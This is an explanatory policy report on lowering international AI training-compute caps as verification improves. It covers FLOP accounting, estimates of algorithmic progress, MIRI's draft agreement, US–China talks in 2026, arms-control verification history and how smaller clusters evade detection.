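# Tying Reductions in AI Compute Caps to Progress in Verification

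## Training-compute caps and why they would have to fall

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Researchers who expect AI systems to become dangerous before anyone can reliably control them have proposed such caps as the core of an international agreement, with the United States and China as its first parties. A fixed cap weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. To hold capability steady, the cap would have to fall, and each government would want to know that its rival had made the same cut. Tying each reduction to progress in verification is meant to address this concern. Verification here means the inspections, chip records and declarations that one state uses to check another's compliance.

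### What a cap counts

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that finds good values for these parameters. The computer processes some data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats. Pre-training does this on a vast body of text and other data. Post-training then refines the model, for instance to follow instructions or reason at length.

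Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A training run's size is its total FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. AI chips are processors that perform enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. They are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion per second in the 16-bit number format. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has the computing capacity of 1,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

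Total and rate together show how many chips a run needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) works this out for a cluster of 16 H100s that uses 8-bit numbers and reaches half its theoretical speed. The cluster would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 16 H100s for twenty years, or about 1,200 of them for a little over three months. A cap can be checked only because a limit on FLOP corresponds to an amount of expensive hardware.

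A compute cap also needs a rule for counting operations. Chips perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, so a developer could argue about what counts as one operation. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw total in the format the developer used.

### Why computation and not capability

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would rather limit what models can do than how much compute is used to train them. But *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, their MIRI paper, explains that developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Developers can estimate the number of floating-point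 operations (FLOP) before a training run begins, so they are unlikely to exceed a cap by accident. Outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. The total also tracks the cost of training and correlates reasonably well with capability, especially while methods stay the same.

Most of the problems come from that last condition. A smaller training run can outperform a larger one if it uses better data or a better algorithm. Researchers also understand pre-training much better than the gains from post-training or inference. Inference, the running of a finished model, can now include long computation on a single question, and a cap on training does not limit it. MIRI also concedes that FLOP accounting has unresolved ambiguities.

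Another difficulty is that governments fear certain capabilities, while the measurable gains from extra compute are in performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes a model's performance, such as its accuracy at predicting the next word, from its capabilities, such as solving coding problems. Scaling laws, the empirical curves that relate training compute to prediction error, describe performance. Nobody can confidently infer from them whether a model could automate AI research. MIRI openly says that any particular threshold is a gamble on capabilities.

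### How a fixed cap loosens

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given quantity of training computation yields. Suppose it grows by a factor g every year. After t years, a run that uses the whole of a cap C has an effective compute of

E = C × g^t

where E is the amount of computation that developers would have needed for the same model with the methods of the day the cap took effect. Take a cap of 10^25 FLOP and g = 3. After one year a run at the cap is worth 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the old methods, after two years 9 × 10^25, after three 2.7 × 10^26. By the fifth year the figure is 2.4 × 10^27, or 243 times the original, and no developer has broken any rule.

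To keep E at its starting value, negotiators would have to divide the cap by g every year. With g = 3, the 10^25 cap falls to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two, and 4.1 × 10^22 after five. It falls by a factor of ten roughly every 25 months.

### How fast efficiency rises

Everything in that schedule depends on g, which no one knows well. The usual value of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which studied models from 2012 to 2023 and focused on pre-training. That value is best treated as a historical estimate because it leaves out most of what developers have since gained from post-training.

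Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures trends in AI, and Google DeepMind later estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The effects of more compute and better methods are hard to separate because the two have grown together, so the researchers compared models within families that share a training recipe and differ only in compute. Within these families, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with an average slope, k, of 0.168. The researchers attribute the improvement at the frontier that k cannot explain, 0.297 capability units a year, to algorithms and data. The annual reduction factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168),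 or about 6.

The 6x estimate has a range of 1x to 50x. The team had only three usable model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 imply yearly gains of about 5x and 4x, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x because its lower k attributes more of the progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the 20x figure but found no strong reason to discard it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

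They also estimate that capability would still climb by about 0.3 units a year if training compute were held constant. The frontier has been climbing by 0.55 units a year, which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On these central estimates, freezing training compute would remove a little less than half of the yearly progress.

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability level that another model has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line, for each capability level, through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least training compute to date. The median slope is 16x a year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60x. Its forecast for the following year is around 20x, with an 80% interval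 from 2x to 200x.

Some of this fall may be illusory. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks or let test questions leak into the training data, and reasoning models owe part of their score to inference compute that the training total omits. Still, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the benchmark paper, agreed in an online exchange about the post that 3x is too low for catch-up progress. Catch-up is also the relevant rate if negotiators set a cap below the existing frontier, since they would then worry about how soon permitted runs could match that frontier's capabilities.

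| Yearly gain, g | Basis | Effective compute of a 10^25 run after two years | Cap needed after two years to offset the gain | Time to a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.6 × 10^27 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months |
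| 60 | MIRI, weighted mean | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

The two right-hand columns assume that g stays constant as the cap falls, but it may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on individual innovations in language-model training. Most brought small gains that were the same at every scale, together less than tenfold and only about a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. The effects of two other changes depended on scale: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer that underlies today's language models, and a new balance between model size and the amount of training data. If large gains need large runs, progress would be slower with everyone training under a low cap than the historical record implies, and the cuts could be gentler. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for such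 an effect. This possible dependence on scale is the best reason to doubt the steeper schedules, though nobody has observed algorithmic progress under an actual cap.

Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues note, citing the 2024 estimates, that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A schedule of steady annual cuts to the cap would have fallen far behind when the transformer appeared.

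### The MIRI draft

The November 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed text available on how a cap might work. Each party would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of total FLOP, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but further training would have to stay under 10^23 FLOP so that developers could not evade the cap by building on an old large model. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring.

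The 10^24 FLOP limit is deliberately low, partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. It is somewhat below the training compute of two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. A run of 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars. Under the formula, if algorithms improve 3x a year, a run of that size matches the effective compute of DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. At 20x a year, it does so in under six. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, so the gap could have closed by the first day. The plan could still meet its own aims, since the team does not regard the frontier models of 2025 as dangerous in the sense it cares about. But the same 10^24 limit would allow more effective compute when the agreement took effect than when it was written.

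After that day the draft relies mainly on slowing g. The parties would restrict research into better training methods, and monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues call these restrictions controversial and say they take no pleasure in them. They argue that capability grows through both computation and algorithms, so if only one were limited, the other could still raise it. If the historical trend in algorithms continued, the size of system that had to be monitored would shrink by a factor of three each year, until even consumer computers had to be monitored. The cap would therefore have to fall further if the research restrictions did less to slow g.

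The draft agreement lets the parties revise the training-compute thresholds. A technical body proposes changes, and its director-general may impose one immediately if delay would create a security risk, but only for thirty days. Keeping the change in place longer requires approval from an executive council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. The same procedure applies to raising and lowering the cap. The articles on training and governance set no timetable for cuts, though an appendix describes a staged route into the agreement as a whole.

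Compliance would be checked through inspections, chip tracking and reporting. Inspectors would visit data centres to see which chips are there and what they are computing. Tracking would follow new chips from the factory to their place of use and include a search for chips already sold. States would have to declare their clusters, chip transfers and larger training runs, so that inspectors could compare these declarations with what they find. MIRI itself doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

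### Where governments stand in late 2026

No international compute cap exists, and Washington and Beijing have not announced negotiations on one, though they have begun to talk about AI. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) described a first dialogue between the two governments shortly before President Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington. The summit produced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a communication channel for serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what notice each side owed the other.

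The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent listed their understanding on human involvement in major military operations among the trip's main achievements. He added that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing China's Xinhua news agency, reports that Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

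Even this modest understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which also reports that Trump used the trip to declare his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training compute.

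The most recent American step is domestic and concerns companies. On 3 December, officials met the signatories of a White House accord on AI and set dates for internal controls and outside auditors, the first at the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists no compute limit among the milestones. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Their militaries had made slow progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents and had not yet finished it.

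## What verification confidence means

Verification confidence is how sure a state is that it would detect, in time to respond, a violation large enough to matter. A government will want this confidence before it accepts a lower cap. Confidence differs from suspicion, which is the state's estimate of how likely its rival is to be cheating already. Inspections that find nothing should lower suspicion, but only to the extent that they would have found a violation if there had been one.

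### Coverage, detection, timeliness and false alarms

Coverage is the share of the relevant chips and sites that the verification system can see, and it depends heavily on whether seeing a chip means locating it or only knowing who owns it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's public data on the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has located data centres that hold 15% of them and has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder can be traced too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so an intelligence agency should be able to locate more than 15%. About 2,600 H100s running at half their theoretical 16-bit speed could perform 10^25 FLOP in three months, and half as many would be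 enough with 8-bit numbers. A million missing chips of that class could therefore supply hundreds of runs of that size.

Inspectors can cover known sites well and still cover almost no secret ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing as separate goals. The history of nuclear inspection supports this separation. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the older safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq, for example, nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

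The probability of detection is the chance that the system detects a particular violation within a stated period. Any figure must specify the violation, since satellites that can detect a giant data centre may miss a shipping container full of chips. For significant diversions of nuclear material, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives the IAEA's target as about 90%. Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three methods that each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation would together have an 87.5% chance if their failures were independent. In practice they may not be, because a state that can frighten its engineers out of reporting a violation can probably also coach them for interviews.

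Timeliness means detecting a violation before the gain from it is irreversible. Suppose inspectors visit each site once a year on a random date. They would have only about a one-in-four chance of arriving during a three-month training run, and some of those visits would fall in its last days. Once the run ends, the developer can copy the model file. Inspectors might find the cluster a month later and shut it down, but the state that sent them could not be sure of finding every copy.

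A system also has a false alarm rate, the share of innocent cases that it flags. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. A screening method that wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 such sites would send inspectors to 200 innocent ones. Making the method more sensitive usually increases that number, and a government that has investigated many false alarms may be slow to act on a real one.

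### Two worked examples

If a verification system has a 30% chance each year of finding a particular covert cluster, the chance that it misses the cluster three years in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The chance that it finds the cluster within those three years is therefore about 66%.

The calculation assumes that the cluster operates for all three years, that the yearly chance of detection stays the same, and that each year's search is independent of the others. The last assumption is the weakest. The 30% may mean that inspectors can see into only the same three of ten hiding places each year. They would then never find a cluster in one of the other seven, and the chance of detection over three years would still be 30%. For real systems, the three-year figure is probably between 30% and 66%. Timing also matters, because detection in the second or third year comes too late if the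 violator finishes its training run within a year.

The next example concerns suspicion. Let s be the probability a state gives to its rival having a secret programme, and d the probability that the system would have caught such a programme. If the system reports nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new suspicion as

s′ = s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)]

If the initial probability that a state has a secret programme is 10%, and a system that would catch 80% of such programmes finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. With a system that would catch only 50%, it falls to about 5%.

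| Suspicion beforehand | After a clean result, d = 50% | After a clean result, d = 80% | After a clean result, d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |

The formula assumes that the system never raises a false alarm, so an innocent rival always gets a clean result. It also assumes that the state knows d for the kind of programme it fears. A rival that understands the system will choose the programme the system is worst at finding, so an average d across all possible programmes is too high. The formula also doesn't determine the state's starting suspicion, which affects the result. After the same clean result, a government that began at 50% is still at 17%, while one that began less suspicious is down to 2%.

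False alarms matter most when the system reports something. With the same 10% starting suspicion and 80% detection rate, if the system flags an innocent rival 10% of the time, an alarm means the chance that the rival has a programme is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would be about 90%. A government might well suspend a treaty at 90%, but at 47% it would be wiser to ask for another inspection.

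### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In the 1970s, American officials used the word "adequate" for the level of verification that a treaty needs. A declassified paper on verifying SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, calls verification adequate when the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what the other side stands to gain. If a state would gain as much from successful cheating as it would lose from being caught, any chance of detection above 50% makes cheating a bad bet. If it would gain nine times as much as it would lose, the chance has to exceed 90%. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, compares cheating to crossing a frozen river, where thinner ice means a higher chance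 of being caught. The ice must be much thinner to keep people back when the water is shallow and the far bank valuable than when the water is deep and the far bank worthless. The worried side has to guess how its rival weighs these gains and losses, so it may demand more verification than deterrence requires.

The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective". Conservative critics thought the earlier approach had excused too much. Leebaert (1987), in the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, rejected that approach's assumption that Soviet violations were irrelevant because they brought so little advantage. He also denied that being able to observe Soviet forces was much the same as being able to detect cheating.

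The usual definition of "effective" comes from Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, who was defending the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement to eliminate American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. In a speech to the National Press Club on 15 December 1987, included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he said the United States wanted to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way" and, if it had, to detect the violation "in time to respond as necessary". Later writers quote a version from the Senate hearings on the treaty. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) reproduces that version from a 1992 Senate report, in which the response must also "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

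The two standards are more alike than the dispute over them suggests. Both focus on discovering significant violations in time, and both accept that small ones may go undetected. The "adequate" standard requires that the risk of discovery be enough to deter the rival, while Nitze's requires that the United States still be able to protect itself if the rival cheats anyway, which is harder to meet when the rival is reckless.

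Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union could hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee, and Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same access in America. But he argued that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train crews for them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. He also told the Senate that hidden missiles would grow steadily less reliable, according to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*. William Colby, a former CIA director, agreed, telling senators that the Soviets might hide several weapons but not "an effective military force", as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

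A test came in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23s, a missile type that the treaty banned, and the US government learned that three Soviet allies had them. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the Senate, puts the undeclared total at 72. By then the Soviet Union had dismantled most of the 1,846 missiles it would destroy under the treaty. The US government called the SS-23s a probable violation but still concluded that the treaty had made the West safer. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition for the next treaty, START I, but added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

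Nitze's test would be harder to meet under a compute cap. He argued that a few hidden missiles could be tolerated because they decay and an army cannot use them without practising in the open. A trained model does not decay in storage, and its owners can test it indoors. A single covert training run might be significant if it produced a model well beyond what the cap allows. Negotiators would therefore have to decide how large a breach counts as significant before anyone could say whether verification was effective.

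### Trust, transparency and readiness

Trust is the expectation that a rival will comply whether or not anyone is watching. A trusting government might put the chance of a secret programme at 2% without any inspections, while a suspicious one might reach the same estimate after a good verification system found no sign of one. But the trusting government has no particular reason to think it would find out if it were wrong, and its estimate might be of little use after a change of leadership in the rival state.

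Transparency is how much a state reveals. A government could publish the address of every data centre it admits to having, and its rival would still not know whether there were others. Confidence can also come from a system that reveals very little. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run agreed code on private inputs and learn only the final result. An inspector could use it to check a claim about a model without seeing the model, though the board doubts that today's versions would withstand every state-level attack. Greater openness also carries a risk, since disclosing a data centre's location and capacity may give away other strategic secrets.

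A tool's technical readiness is how soon states could use it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates methods by feasibility and preparation time. Human sources, such as spies, whistleblowers and interviews, rate high on feasibility and take less than a year to prepare. Baker and colleagues also regard whistleblower programmes as ready to implement, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. They expect that security features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but these features still face unsolved technical problems. A milestone that required only that a tool be in place could therefore be met without much gain in confidence.

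### When governments read the same data differently

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both governments said they were complying, but the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations based on seismic recordings.

Seismologists turn the size of a seismic wave into an explosive yield with a formula fitted to past explosions. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that the American formula relied on tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so an explosion of the same size produces a stronger signal there, and analysts have to subtract a correction. Without such a correction, the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton American explosion in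 Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons.

With too small a correction, legal Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine found that with the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still measured above the limit, but by no more than random error would produce if every test had been within it.

The Soviet government knew the true yields, so its denial was not an independent reading of the data. The disagreement inside Washington is more informative. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that six agencies examined the question in 1987 and split three to three. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was probable, but the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office did, and Reagan sided with them. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988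 supported the larger correction, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.

Hafemeister believes the charge was politically motivated, because it eased the pressure on Washington to accept a complete test ban, and van der Vink and Paine agree. Paine worked for an environmental group that had arranged seismic monitoring with Soviet scientists, so neither account is neutral, but the 1988 measurements support their technical argument.

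The uncertainty was open to misuse. In early 1987 the Defense Department told senators that seismic estimates had a "factor-of-two" uncertainty, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or less, and that three such tests in a row had about a 1 in 64,000 chance of all doing so. The second figure, like the 66% in the earlier example, assumes independent errors. A wrong correction for the rock would shift every measurement the same way, and a cheat could exploit only that kind of error.

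Calibration with explosions of known size would have removed much of the doubt. The treaty's original protocol provided for an exchange of data on such explosions, but only once the treaty was ratified, and senators' doubts about measuring Soviet tests helped delay ratification. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

The same problem could arise with a compute cap. Suppose the cap is 3 × 10^24 FLOP and inspectors establish from power records that 1,000 H100s ran for 100 days. The run broke the cap if the chips averaged half of their theoretical 16-bit speed (4.3 × 10^24 FLOP), but not if they averaged 30% (2.6 × 10^24 FLOP). Baker and colleagues list estimating this utilisation rate as an open research problem.

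### Can anyone measure it?

Engineers can measure parts of verification confidence by planting test cases and counting how many the system finds. Baker and colleagues call for this kind of adversarial testing. Koopmanschap and Barten report one small trial, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. But nobody had hidden those sites, so the trial does not measure how often the classifier would detect a data centre that a state was trying to conceal.

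Historical records are a weak substitute. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement: nonproliferation treaties, US–Soviet arms limits and test bans. That is encouraging, but those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and undiscovered violations would not be in the record. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which models an arms-control inspection mathematically, acknowledges that data for setting the model's probabilities are hard to find. The proliferation paper that cites the IAEA's 90% target fits its detection curve to that target, so the curve is not independent evidence of how often inspectors succeed.

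Even if the detection rate were known perfectly, each government would still have to make its own initial estimate of how likely cheating is and decide how much risk to accept. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025), a work on systems engineering, defines verification confidence as an agent's degree of belief in an assessment, so two competent agents can hold different values. Analysts can ask officials for their probabilities and check whether they are consistent, but measurements from the equipment can't provide a single level of confidence that all governments share.

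Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament in Uppsala have tried to measure something more accessible. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, a product of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, score the "verification intensity" of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- the depth of access that inspectors get
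- whether inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections are automatic or a party can delay or refuse them
- provisions on national technical means, such as satellites
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0, while automatic inspections and the phases covered each have 1.5. Independence and national technical means have lower weights. Users of the online tool can adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

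START I scores highest, at 58.69, followed by its successor New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, scores 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons average about 14 points more than the others, but there are many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain these better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other, whereas agreements among many states tend to have weaker checks. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and inspections triggered by set events to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data.

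Intensity describes the checks a treaty provides for. It does not measure how likely those checks are to catch a given violation, how soon they would catch it, or how often they would wrongly accuse a compliant party. Counting inspections, as American and Soviet negotiators did in 1963 when they deadlocked over seven a year or three, has the same weakness. Daily visits to every declared data centre would score high on intensity but might never find a covert cluster. The INF Treaty has one of the highest scores on the list, yet the United States learned of the 72 SS-23s from an East German announcement. Less intensive monitoring can still be reliable. Test-ban monitoring relies mainly on remote sensors, including an international network of 300 stations, and Baker found no known major failure in that network's record.

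## Why a lower cap is harder to verify

A lower cap is harder to verify mainly because a violator needs fewer chips to break it, and a small cluster is harder for outsiders to detect. Chips that inspectors missed at the start also matter more, since a hidden stock that is only a small fraction of a high cap can exceed a low one many times over.

### How many chips a run needs

The number of chips that can reach a cap of C FLOP in a run lasting T seconds is

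N = C / (r × T)

where r is the number of operations that each chip performs per second. The tables that Scher and colleagues give for clusters of different sizes imply an r of about 10^15 for one H100-equivalent, which is an H100's full theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers or half its speed with 8-bit numbers. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

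| Cap (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for a 100-day run | Power drawn by the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 11,600 | 8 MW |
| 10^25 | 1,160 | 810 kW |
| 10^24 | 116 | 81 kW |
| 10^23 | 12 | 8 kW |

The last column assumes 700 watts per chip, which Scher and colleagues compare to the consumption of an average American home. A run at the highest cap in the table therefore uses as much power as 11,600 homes, and a run at the lowest uses as much as a dozen. A whole site draws somewhat more power than its chips, because it also has to power and cool the rest of the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt per chip.

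These numbers depend on the assumptions. If chips reach only half their theoretical 16-bit speed, every entry in the middle column doubles. A violator could use fewer chips for longer, for example 32 chips for a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, though inspectors would have more time to find them. A breach may also have to be large before anyone considers it significant. Exceeding a 10^24 cap tenfold takes 1,160 chips running for 100 days, the same number needed to reach a 10^25 cap. But under any of these assumptions, a cap that is ten times lower takes a tenth as many chips to break.

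If negotiators lowered a 10^26 cap just fast enough to offset a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the smallest cluster that could break it in 100 days would shrink from 11,600 H100-equivalents to 116 in a little over four years. With a sixfold yearly gain, it would take about two and a half years. These figures understate the change, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this will make small pockets of computing even harder to detect.

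Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that state a limit. One would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. A 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP needs about 116,000 chips drawing 81 megawatts, while a run of the same length at 10^24 needs about 116 chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which proposed the lowest limit, agrees that a high cap is easier to monitor but gave more weight to caution.

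### What inspectors can see at each size

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the operator needs a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove it. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Cooling towers beside such a small building would therefore look odd in a satellite image.

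At 1,000 chips, the operator can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 chips, the cluster fits in a 12-metre container and uses a type of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. A cluster of 12 chips is below the size a state would have to declare under MIRI's draft, so finding one would not establish a violation unless inspectors could also show what it had been computing.

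The evidence for a 10-megawatt limit on satellite detection is weak. It comes from the small classifier trial described earlier, which missed four sites with capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The trial therefore can't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail. Intelligence agencies may also do better than a classifier built from public data.

Electricity records also become less useful as the cap falls. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady loads, but inspectors could conceivably visit them all. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters in case one has become a secret data centre. At 100 kilowatts,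 the cluster is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers, too many to inspect.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with deliberate concealment, even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, although the largest would be difficult to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a state could probably hide individual clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. Such a cluster could perform about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Even a cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore not be safe from a determined state, since two or three such clusters would have enough computing power to break it. Breaking a 10^24 cap would require hiding only about a fortieth of one cluster.

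Scher and colleagues rate the methods that one country could use to check another's chips, by the size of the cluster. Their ratings for the main methods are:

| Method | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | very useful | very useful | somewhat | – | – |
| Power monitoring | very useful | very useful | – | – | – |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
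| Supply-chain tracking | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | – | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |

Satellites and power monitoring stop being useful as clusters shrink, which leaves inspectors dependent on people and paperwork. A rating of "Somewhat" means a method helps but nobody should rely on it. No method has a rating for a single chip, which would take 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

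The ratings are expert judgements without detection probabilities, and some look generous. Scher and colleagues argue that even a carefully compartmentalised state project involves many people, any of whom might report it. That is plausible for 10,000 chips, which need builders, electricians and cooling engineers, but a container with 116 chips needs far fewer people. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that smaller sites leave fewer traces of every kind. Whistleblowers are therefore probably less useful for detecting smaller sites.

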